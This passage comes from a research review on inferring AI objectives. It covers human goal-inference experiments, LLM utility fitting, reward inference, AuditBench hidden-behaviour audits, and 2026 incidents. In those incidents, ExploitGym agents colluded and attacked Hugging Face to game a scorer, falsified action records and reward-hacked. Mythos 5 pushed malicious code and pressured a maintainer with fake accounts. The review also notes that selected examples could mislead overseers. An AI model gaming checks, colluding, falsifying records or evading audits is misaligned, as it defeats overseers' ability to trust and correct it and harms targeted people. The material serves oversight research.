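AISI's agenda cites Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result that a simple contract, paying the agent a fixed share of what it produces, gives the best guarantee to an employer who doesn't know everything the agent could do. The result assumes that no available action could severely harm the employer, but overseers of advanced AI worry about exactly that kind of harm. AISI asks what the best contract would be without this assumption, when making harm less likely also makes the system less useful. It asks the same about training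 systems to ignore the future. A system trained this way would be more like the short-sighted follower whose payoffs a leader can learn, but it might be worse at any task that requires planning.

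## How well do people infer an agent's objective?

The bounds in the earlier sections apply to an ideal reasoner, who considers every candidate objective and weighs each observation correctly. In experiments, people come close to this ideal when they guess where an agent is heading, but they do much worse when they work out how an agent trades one thing off against another.

### Guessing where an agent is going

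In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze. They told the participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied in the alien's path, the position of C and whether the wall in the middle of the maze had a gap.

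When the alien walked around the end of a solid wall, participants thought A and B were about equally likely goals, since this was the shortest way to both. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, they rated B less likely after seeing the same movements, because an alien heading there would have gone through the gap. IRL also compares an agent's actions with others it could have taken.

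Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three Bayesian models of a noisily rational agent that is penalized for every step, and with a simpler rule based only on the alien's latest move. The Bayesian models differ in the goals they allow. In a second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

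| What the model assumes | Judging partway | Looking back | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but no single model fits all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people pick the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen. In each experiment, the model that best matched the ratings also made the alien's movements most probable. But in the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model, and most of the difference came from a few animations designed to distinguish them. The correlations also measure agreement between the models and an average person, so they don't show how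 often any individual found the right goal.

The changing-goal model fitted best with a 25% chance of the goal changing after each step in the first experiment, and 65% in the second. Someone who expects goals to change that often gives little weight to older behaviour. This makes sense when watching a person run errands, but an overseer who reasoned this way about a system with a fixed objective would make little use of most of a long record.

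### A car that demonstrates its objective

Huang and colleagues tested whether people could learn a set of trade-offs, which is a more complex objective than a destination. They used a simulated self-driving car whose reward was a weighted sum of five features: closeness to another car, acceleration, departures from its starting speed, turning and distance from its goal. To teach people these trade-offs, the car chose examples of its own driving from 21,216 traffic situations, each with three lanes and one other car.

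A program picked the situations one at a time. It looked for the one in which the car's best driving would most increase the learner's probability for the true weights, and stopped after ten examples or when another would not help. To calculate this, the program needs a model of how people learn from what they see. In the exact model, the learner rejects every set of weights under which the observed path is not the best possible one. Huang and colleagues also tried approximate models, which relax this in one of two ways:

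- The learner keeps a set of weights as long as its best path is within some distance τ of the observed path, and rejects it otherwise.
- The learner never rejects anything outright, but makes each set of weights less likely in proportion to exp(−λ*d*), where *d* is the distance between the two paths and λ sets how quickly the probability falls.

They measured distance by the difference in reward, by the physical gap between the paths, or by whether the car performed the same manoeuvre. If distance means lost reward, the second rule has the same formula as a noisily rational agent, except that the car drives perfectly and the noise is in the observer's judgement. The researchers chose values of τ and λ that made several examples useful, because they assumed people would need more than one. They didn't estimate these values from human data.

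Each participant saw the examples chosen under one of the models, then six new situations, each with four possible paths. For each situation, they picked the path they thought the car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was the confidence rating if they were right and minus that rating if they were wrong. The researchers excluded 30 people who could not recall the car's possible goals, which left 161 in the analysis.

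People scored highest when taught with the approximate model that used the physical gap between paths and a firm cut-off. Their scores were significantly higher than those of people taught with the exact model (p = 0.025, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large 2.5% of the time). However, the researchers had picked this model as the best of five before comparing it with the exact model, which makes a lucky result more likely. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one.

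### Why the perfect example taught so little

The exact model chose only one example because every rival set of weights would have produced a path at least slightly different from the one shown, so a perfect reasoner could reject them all at once. A person can't do this by eye, because if two objectives lead to paths that differ by a few centimetres, the two drives will probably look the same to someone watching an animation.

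Showing people more examples did not by itself improve their scores; the correlation between the two was only 0.03. Scores depended on which manoeuvres people had seen. There were three types of informative situation, each with two possible manoeuvres: the car could merge in front of another car or behind it, follow a car ahead or overtake it, and speed up or change lanes when another car was close behind.

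People who had seen the car make only one manoeuvre of a pair tended to assume that it would always do the same. If they had seen it cut in front but never merge behind, they did worse on tests where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues gave each test a score equal to the number of examples people had seen of the correct manoeuvre or, if they had seen none, minus the number of examples of the opposite one. This score had a correlation of 0.83 with performance.

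The researchers had noticed this pattern in their own results, so they ran a further experiment in which 53 people saw examples that covered every manoeuvre. They compared the results with those of 28 people who had watched the car in eight random situations. Neither the best learner model alone (p = 0.23) nor random examples covering every manoeuvre (p = 0.159) did significantly better than the eight random situations. Combining the model with full coverage did, but only barely (p = 0.049), and the researchers had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

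Examples of both manoeuvres help because they show when the car switches from one to the other, which depends on its weights. But they would also help someone who just copied the car's behaviour in similar situations. Huang and colleagues suggest that their participants may have done some of this copying, or first guessed the manoeuvre and then filled in the details. Good scores on their test therefore don't prove that participants had learned the car's objective.

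### Expectations, tests and feedback

A demonstration is most informative when it differs from what the learner expects. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 for each step. It first makes a two-step detour around some mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least as large as for two steps. In the next layout, avoiding the mud takes four extra steps. Someone who saw the first detour might expect another, but the robot drives straight through, so the penalty for mud can't be larger than for four steps.

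Their method samples the weights a learner might still believe, works out the route each would predict, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most weights. They tested it on 216 people with three grid tasks. Participants knew which features mattered but not their weights. After five to seven demonstrations of a task, they had to find the robot's best route in six new layouts.

People succeeded in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. A test was hard if few of the weights a learner might still consider possible led to the right route. The new method raised success on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, with no significant overall gain. By the researchers' measure, all sets of demonstrations for a task contained the same total information, so an ideal reasoner would have learned equally well from any of them.

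People were also less confident on harder tests, with a correlation of −0.36 between difficulty and confidence, so they had a modest sense of what they had not learned. An overseer's doubts may be a useful sign that she needs more evidence, but her confidence is a poor reason to stop gathering it.

Testing people while they learn seems to work better than changing the demonstrations alone. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a program that uses a large set of possible weights to estimate what the learner believes. After a few demonstrations, it asks the learner to predict a route. A wrong answer suggests a particular misunderstanding. For instance, someone who sends the robot on a long detour probably overestimates the penalty for crossing mud. The program then shows the correct route, gives another demonstration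 on the same point and tests the learner again.

Teaching people with feedback reduced the regret in their answers by 43% compared with a baseline teaching method. Regret is the reward a robot would lose by taking the predicted route instead of the best one. The reduction could mean that more people found the best route, or that their mistakes lost less reward.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes an apparent limit in earlier work on how well people understand nuanced robot behaviour, whatever the teaching method. In Narayan's study, participants watched a robot act wrongly and corrected it. The results suggest that this, together with explaining their reasoning aloud, helped them remember the robot's policy. The participants who predicted the robot's behaviour best reasoned in the style of inverse reinforcement learning, first estimating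 the reward weights and then planning with them. But people who are better at the task may be more likely to choose that approach, so teaching it to everyone might not help.

### When the system does not help

The teaching programs in these studies used the agent's true weights to decide what to show. An overseer of a language model has no such weights, but she can borrow the parts of these methods that need only the system's behaviour. With the booking agent, she could look for two similar menus, one where it books the flight with the highest commission and one where it doesn't. She could also write down a prediction before looking at each booking, which would give her the feedback that helped people learn about the robots.

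An overseer without a helpful system is closer to the position of the people who watched the car in random situations, most of which were uninformative. The measured benefit of teaching in that study was small and uncertain. A busy overseer might gain more from a helpful system than the participants did, because informative situations can be much rarer in ordinary work than among the eight those participants saw.

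A system could also use a model of the learner to mislead her without acting against its objective. For example, the car could show people every occasion on which it cut in front and none on which it merged behind. A perfect reasoner would never reject the true weights after watching these examples, because the car drives optimally under those weights in each one. But in Huang and colleagues' study, people who happened to see only one manoeuvre did worse on the other than people who had seen neither. The study did not examine deliberate deception, but its results suggest that selected examples of genuine behaviour can leave an overseer worse informed than no examples at all.

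### From driving and grids to language models

These tasks were much simpler than overseeing a language model. Baker and colleagues asked people to choose among three marked goals, and an ideal reasoner needs at most 1.6 bits of information to identify the right one. The grid tasks had three features each, and people knew what they were. The car and the robots also pursued a fixed objective perfectly. If people solve only 40% of the hard tests under these conditions, they are unlikely to do better just by watching a system that makes mistakes when there are dozens of unknown features.

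The participants were not professional investigators, however, and they had little time and no tools. An overseer can spend weeks on a system, keep notes and use a computer to apply Bayes' rule, but she has to come up with the candidate objectives herself. The experiments provide little evidence of how well people do this, because the researchers told participants which goals or features to consider.

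Prior assumptions may also matter more with language models. In the grid tasks, Lee and colleagues replaced mud and other objects with abstract shapes so that people could not rely on what they already knew. People watching the simulated car may have owed some of their correct answers to years of experience with human drivers. A language model writes like a person, so an overseer may assume that it has familiar human motives. If she is wrong, that assumption could slow her down or keep her from considering the true objective at all.

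## How well do these methods work on language models?

With automated methods, researchers can ask a language model far more questions than they could by hand, and some methods also generate candidate objectives. So far these methods have worked best when researchers knew roughly what to look for or had records of the model's training.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and looked for a utility function (the economists' counterpart of a reward function) that would explain all the answers at once. Their procedure has five steps:

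1. Write 500 short outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth.
2. Show the model two of them, labelled A and B, and have it reply with one letter. Ask ten times, with some randomness in the model's replies, then swap the labels and ask again.
3. Give every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and find the values that best fit the recorded choices.
4. Pick new pairs whose fitted averages are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. Ask about these pairs and fit the values again.
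5. Check how often the fitted utilities predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

The third step uses a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies around its average from one answer to the next. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time. If they are 2 apart, it should do so 98% of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one gives each outcome its own amount of noise.

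The fourth step saves a lot of questions. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but in principle about 3,770 error-free answers could be enough to rank them all.

Larger models gave more consistent answers, and a utility function predicted their choices better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options contained a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. All these results come from answers to questions, so they are only weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

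The best-known results are exchange rates between goods, such as lives saved in different countries. The researchers fitted a utility curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each good, where *N* is the quantity. The curves for GPT-4o gave one life in Japan about the same utility as ten in the United States.

This calculation magnifies small errors. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*), so a tenfold rate corresponds to a difference in *b* of only 2.3*a*. An error of *a* in that difference would multiply or divide the rate by 2.7.

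### Do the answers depend on wording and order?

A common criticism of such surveys is that a model's answers shift with the wording of the question and the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues found strong order effects when a model had no clear preference between two outcomes. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4o tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50/50 split.

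The researchers interpret the habit of choosing the same letter in both orders as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging the answers led to better predictions of new choices. But averaging would also improve predictions if the model had a bias towards one letter. Averaging can also hide weak preferences. A model that slightly prefers *x* but has a stronger habit of answering A will choose A in both orders, and the average will make it look indifferent.

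They also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions inside long software-engineering tasks. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from different versions of the questions were highly correlated. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence about any single comparison. Almost any wording should put a fall in global poverty above an asteroid strike, and such easy cases raise the correlation. The order of two outcomes with similar value could still switch when the wording changes.

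Changing the role the model plays has a much larger effect. When a model answered as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A fitted utility function therefore describes a model under particular instructions. An overseer who wants to know what a booking agent pursues should at least question it under the instructions it is deployed with.

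All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

### Inferring a reward from a model's outputs

In an early attempt to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) used a known reward to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then tried to recover that reward from the results.

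Their method compares toxic text, which represents the model before this training, with non-toxic text, which represents the model afterwards. The method looks for a reward function that scores the non-toxic text higher, and it penalises wrong rankings more heavily than it rewards correct ones. The function is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes internally.

The researchers used 1,500 labelled sentences for this and tested the result on another 500, half of them toxic. The inferred reward function classified 84% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

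These figures measure agreement with the toxicity labels, not with the reward used in training. The inferred functions classified the sentences slightly better than that reward did, so they can't have been exact copies of it. The ambiguity that theory predicts also appeared in the 70-million-parameter model. Each of 60 rounds of fitting produced a different reward function, and the researchers picked out eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some of these mainly punished toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones.

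Retraining is a more direct test because it shows whether the inferred reward leads to the same behaviour. The table gives the measured probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before reward training | Trained on the known reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

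For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the original. The result for the larger model is less informative, since even the original reward barely changed its behaviour.

When the original training had gone badly, the reward function inferred from the smaller model did no better than chance. An overseer who gets this result can't tell whether the model has no clear objective or the method failed to find one.

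The method's main weakness for an overseer is that it needs examples sorted by the property in question. She would have to suspect toxicity before she could collect toxic and non-toxic sentences. In a simpler experiment with single adjectives, Joselowitz and colleagues found that adding toxic examples made the inferred function more precise, while adding non-toxic ones made it less precise. The most useful examples may therefore be the hardest for an overseer of a well-behaved model to get.

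### Describing a training reward in plain language

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that gives each reply a single score without explaining it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that describes such a reward as a short weighted list of objectives in plain English. The method needs the reward scores and several checkpoints, which are copies of the language model saved during training.

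Obj-Disco builds its list one objective at a time:

1. It samples 100 prompts and keeps the 25 for which the current list predicts the reward scores worst.
2. A language model reads how the replies to these prompts changed during training, three prompts at a time, and suggests objectives that could explain the changes.
3. Other language models score the replies on each suggestion. Obj-Disco picks the suggestion that most reduces the remaining error.
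4. It keeps that objective only if different AI judges interpret it in much the same way and the scores follow a smooth trend over training.

In one case, the reward model was supposed to encourage helpful replies. Obj-Disco described it as favouring specific and clear advice (weight 0.35), longer replies (0.27) and more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). An overseer could have found the first two by reading a few replies, but might easily have missed the third.

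Chen and colleagues report that the method captures over 90% of reward behaviour. To calculate this figure, they trained a new copy of the model on the list of objectives the method found, then divided its score under the original reward by the score of the model trained on that reward directly. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of objectives found. The test is demanding in one respect, because the list has to be good enough to train a model.

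However, the ratio doesn't subtract what the model scored before training. If the model scored 0.7 before training and 0.8 after training on the original reward, training on a list that led to no improvement would still get 0.7/0.8, or 88%. A simpler method, which asks a language model for the whole list at once, also came close to Obj-Disco in some experiments.

### What people made of the descriptions

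In the first of three small human studies by Chen and colleagues, 20 people saw examples of how replies had changed and tried to pick the right objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco chose the examples and 25.5% of the time when the examples were random, about the same as guessing. If the wrong answers were evenly spread, each answer at 39.9% accuracy gave about 0.08 bits of information about the objective, out of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four.

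In the second study, 16 people saw a reply from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They chose the reply from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the simpler method's model and 20.6% for the untrained model. In the third study, 15 people scored replies on the discovered objectives, and their scores correlated at 0.497 with the AI judges' scores. So the descriptions help, but people and AI judges often disagree about how to apply them.

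The most useful result for an overseer comes from the reward model that encouraged permissiveness. Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 attempts, while the simpler method never listed one. Choosing from 15 objectives prepared in advance succeeded 44.1% of the time, which is not significantly worse than Obj-Disco. An AI judge decided which objectives counted as misaligned, though the researchers also looked at some of the model's replies to confirm the behaviour.

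Obj-Disco can only find objectives that changed the replies it analyzes. If a reward encourages a behavior that appears only in rare situations, the 100 sampled prompts will probably not elicit it. Few outsiders could use the method on a commercial model, because they would need the model's checkpoints and reward scores.

### Searching for planted behaviours

The first three methods start with a list of outcomes, a set of labels or a reward. *AuditBench* tests a harder task, in which an investigator knows only that something may be wrong with a model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers also trained all 56 models not to confess, half of them with a more effective method.

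The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote up to about 25,000 tokens of questions and notes, then gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if an AI judge decided any of the ten was right. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs, so every figure in this table comes from 896 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
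| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts many of the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from another auditing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

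The three best tools use a second AI to write varied prompts. When the investigator wrote the prompts for the same techniques itself, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no more often than with ordinary chat.

Success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

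The best tool probably did so well on the models trained on documents because those documents described the behaviour. When the tool has such a model continue a plain text, the model may write something similar. The tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models with the weaker training against confessing, and in 82.6% with the stronger training. On the hardest models, those trained on conversations with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than ordinary chat.

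An objective that a model picks up by accident may be more like the hardest cases, since the model's training data would probably contain no documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models best represent future systems. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally.

### Why good evidence did not always help

The investigator failed to use clear evidence that some tools produced. Sheshadri and colleagues identify several reasons, the simplest being that the investigator often ignored a tool. For example, one tool had the model continue plain text from openings that the investigator had to write itself. In two thirds of the runs with this tool, the investigator never used it.

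Other tools distracted the investigator. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did without them, and often followed up suspicions that were irrelevant to the planted behaviour. It identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes with models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. The adjustment meant to make models honest hurt the investigator's results more, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

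Relevant evidence doesn't help an investigator who can't form the right hypothesis from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. A tool that reads the model's internal activity found features related to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding instead of checking for cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

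However, a good clue can help an investigator find a planted behaviour. One such behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When a tool had the model write user messages, the model invented users who worked there. The investigator then tried claiming different employers and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

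### What counts as finding an objective?

A planted behaviour isn't always an objective. A model that flatters every user may just have a habit. Trying to make users emotionally attached is closer to an objective, because it could explain many different replies. The success rates in *AuditBench* measure how often the investigator can describe a pattern of behaviour, which is easier than showing what the model is optimising.

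The ten-guess limit is also lenient. An investigator who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the best tool did. With that list, four error-free yes/no answers could in principle identify the behaviour. The investigator didn't have the list, and it usually failed with ordinary chat even after writing 25,000 tokens. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in coming up with the right hypothesis, which the information-theoretic bounds don't account for.

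A real overseer would also have to work out which of the ten guesses was right. The benchmark doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and every model in it has a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model.

A human investigator or a more capable AI might use the same evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what tools reveal and what investigators find may narrow as AI agents improve. But by then developers would also be auditing more capable models, which might be better at hiding things.

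### What one unit of effort buys

The four methods don't share a unit of effort, and only two of them come with a measured chance of finding something unexpected.

| Method | Unit of effort | What it buys | No comparable figure for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility fitting | One forced choice | At most one bit about the ranking of listed outcomes | The chance of finding an objective that isn't on the list |
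| IRL on outputs | 1,500 labelled sentences | A toxicity classifier that is right 84–89% of the time | The chance of finding an objective without labels |
| Obj-Disco | One full run, with reward scores and checkpoints | A 59% chance of listing a misaligned objective in one case study | Other misaligned rewards |
| *AuditBench*, ordinary chat | 25,000 tokens from the investigator | A 36% chance that one of ten guesses is right | False accusations |
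| *AuditBench*, best tool | The same, plus a helper model | A 58% chance that one of ten guesses is right | False accusations |

Repeating a method helps only if the runs don't all miss the same thing. In the Obj-Disco case study, three independent runs would have about a 93% chance of listing a misaligned objective at least once. The average for *AuditBench* doesn't give a similar estimate for repeated runs because some behaviours were much easier to find than others.

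One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. At that rate, an overseer would need 16 runs on average, or about 400,000 tokens. With the best tool, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs, or about 27,000 tokens per success, not counting the tokens the tool itself used. For the behaviour about protecting animals, ordinary chat also took about 27,000 tokens per success.

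An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that she can check every guess reliably. If a run with the best tool finds nothing, the probability falls to about 30%. If the model is like the hardest ones in *AuditBench*, on which the average success rate was 22.2%, it falls only to about 44%.

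## What did investigators learn from the agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during cybersecurity tests. *AuditBench* had planted a known behaviour in each model, so it could mark every guess right or wrong, but investigators of the July attacks had no known answer to check against. One team tried to work out the agents' motives from records of what they had done and written. Another put a model back in the same situation, changed the information it had, and checked whether it acted differently.

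### Why did agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early accounts gave a simple motive. Thubron wrote in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the models had hacked Hugging Face to steal benchmark answers.

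Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents' main objective was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

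The order of events is strong evidence that stealing answers was not the agents' objective. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents took less than four hours to develop a universal cheat, which let them work out the flag for any task. An agent that only wanted the answer could have submitted it and stopped. But these agents kept working for days because, as their reasoning shows, they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that got its flag without using the specified weakness. Agents trying to steal answers would also have had no reason to avoid seeing them, but these agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags and described agents that had already seen theirs as "poisoned".

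The break-in fits both motives, just as the first customer's booking fitted both low price and commission. The agents' behaviour after they had the flags separates the two. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared. An overseer who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have found their behaviour very hard to explain.

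The messages support the same conclusion. By 10 July most of them concerned ways to trick the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. The agents hoped that other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face would contain clues about the scoring. Many were confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. They were often right, since the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

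The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack were more mixed. According to Greenblatt, the most common was to learn how the scorer worked, but some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for shared equipment and credentials. The drop in activity on 12 July adds little evidence about the agents' aims. Wijk and colleagues attribute it partly to the lack of useful results about the scorer, but many of the agents' runs also ended at about that time.

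The agents tried to understand the scorer only as a means to another goal. They may have wanted a passing score for themselves or to help the other agents, and the records do not fully separate these motives. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that gathered information for the rest. This is weak evidence of loyalty to the group, or of how an agent weighs its own score against the group's, because the agents who recruited them often picked ones that had little budget left and so had little to lose. One recruiter argued that the agent it was recruiting had no score to lose because it was already poisoned. One researcher noted that OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some cases, but the effect of that training was outside the scope of the investigation.

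### How far could the investigators trust their evidence?

Wijk and colleagues say that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones they could have investigated by hand.

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts are good evidence of how the attack unfolded, but they overstate how much of the agents' effort went into it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some the investigators already had. Even this larger set leaves out most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, so it can't show how a typical agent behaved. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after each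 return visit.

The records were also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified records of what a command had done in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases the team found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

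The agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, so that reasoning is better evidence of their motives than the falsification might suggest. The investigators aren't sure why, but the apparent reason is that the agents didn't expect the scorer to read it. A strategic system has less reason to shape text that it thinks nobody will use against it. The agents also wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, which an agent preparing an excuse would be unlikely to write.

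The AI assistants were a more serious problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the assistant's account did not make the deception clear. A second assistant, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

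Reading more transcripts with the same assistant would not remove such a bias. The bias matters most for findings about deception. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but an assistant that tends to overlook deception could produce that finding even if the agents were often motivated to deceive. The conclusion about the scorer is less vulnerable to this bias because it depends partly on when the agents obtained the flags and what they did next. Counts also changed with the definition. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches found about 50%.

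### Replaying an attack with different information

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident on 28 July. According to AISI's count, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

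Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI's first report, quoted by Willison, said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that they were real. The model might have mistaken them for simulated people, or it might have been ready to attack real people and found a reason to call them simulated. The transcript fits both explanations, but they predict different behaviour if the model gets better information about whether its targets are real.

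Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI:

1. They took the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and condensed it into a summary. Models working on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries, because they can't keep the whole record in view.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
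3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

Investigators ran 25 continuations at each of nine clarification counts, from zero to 16. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said in most runs that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. If its true rate of doing this were below about 89%, the chance of seeing it in all 25 runs would be less than 5%.

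The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. AISI finds this concerning, though an operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt rather than in a summary. The explicit prohibition did stop most of the attacks, after facts about who would be harmed had stopped none. But the researchers added it on top of all 16 clarifications, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the prohibition would have had alone.

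An overseer who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have wrongly expected it to stop. The model was not necessarily lying, because a direct question makes a model consider harm, which it may not do while working on a task. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that led to an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without access to the training data.

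Six of the seven models in the researchers' main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

### Were the stated reasons sincere?

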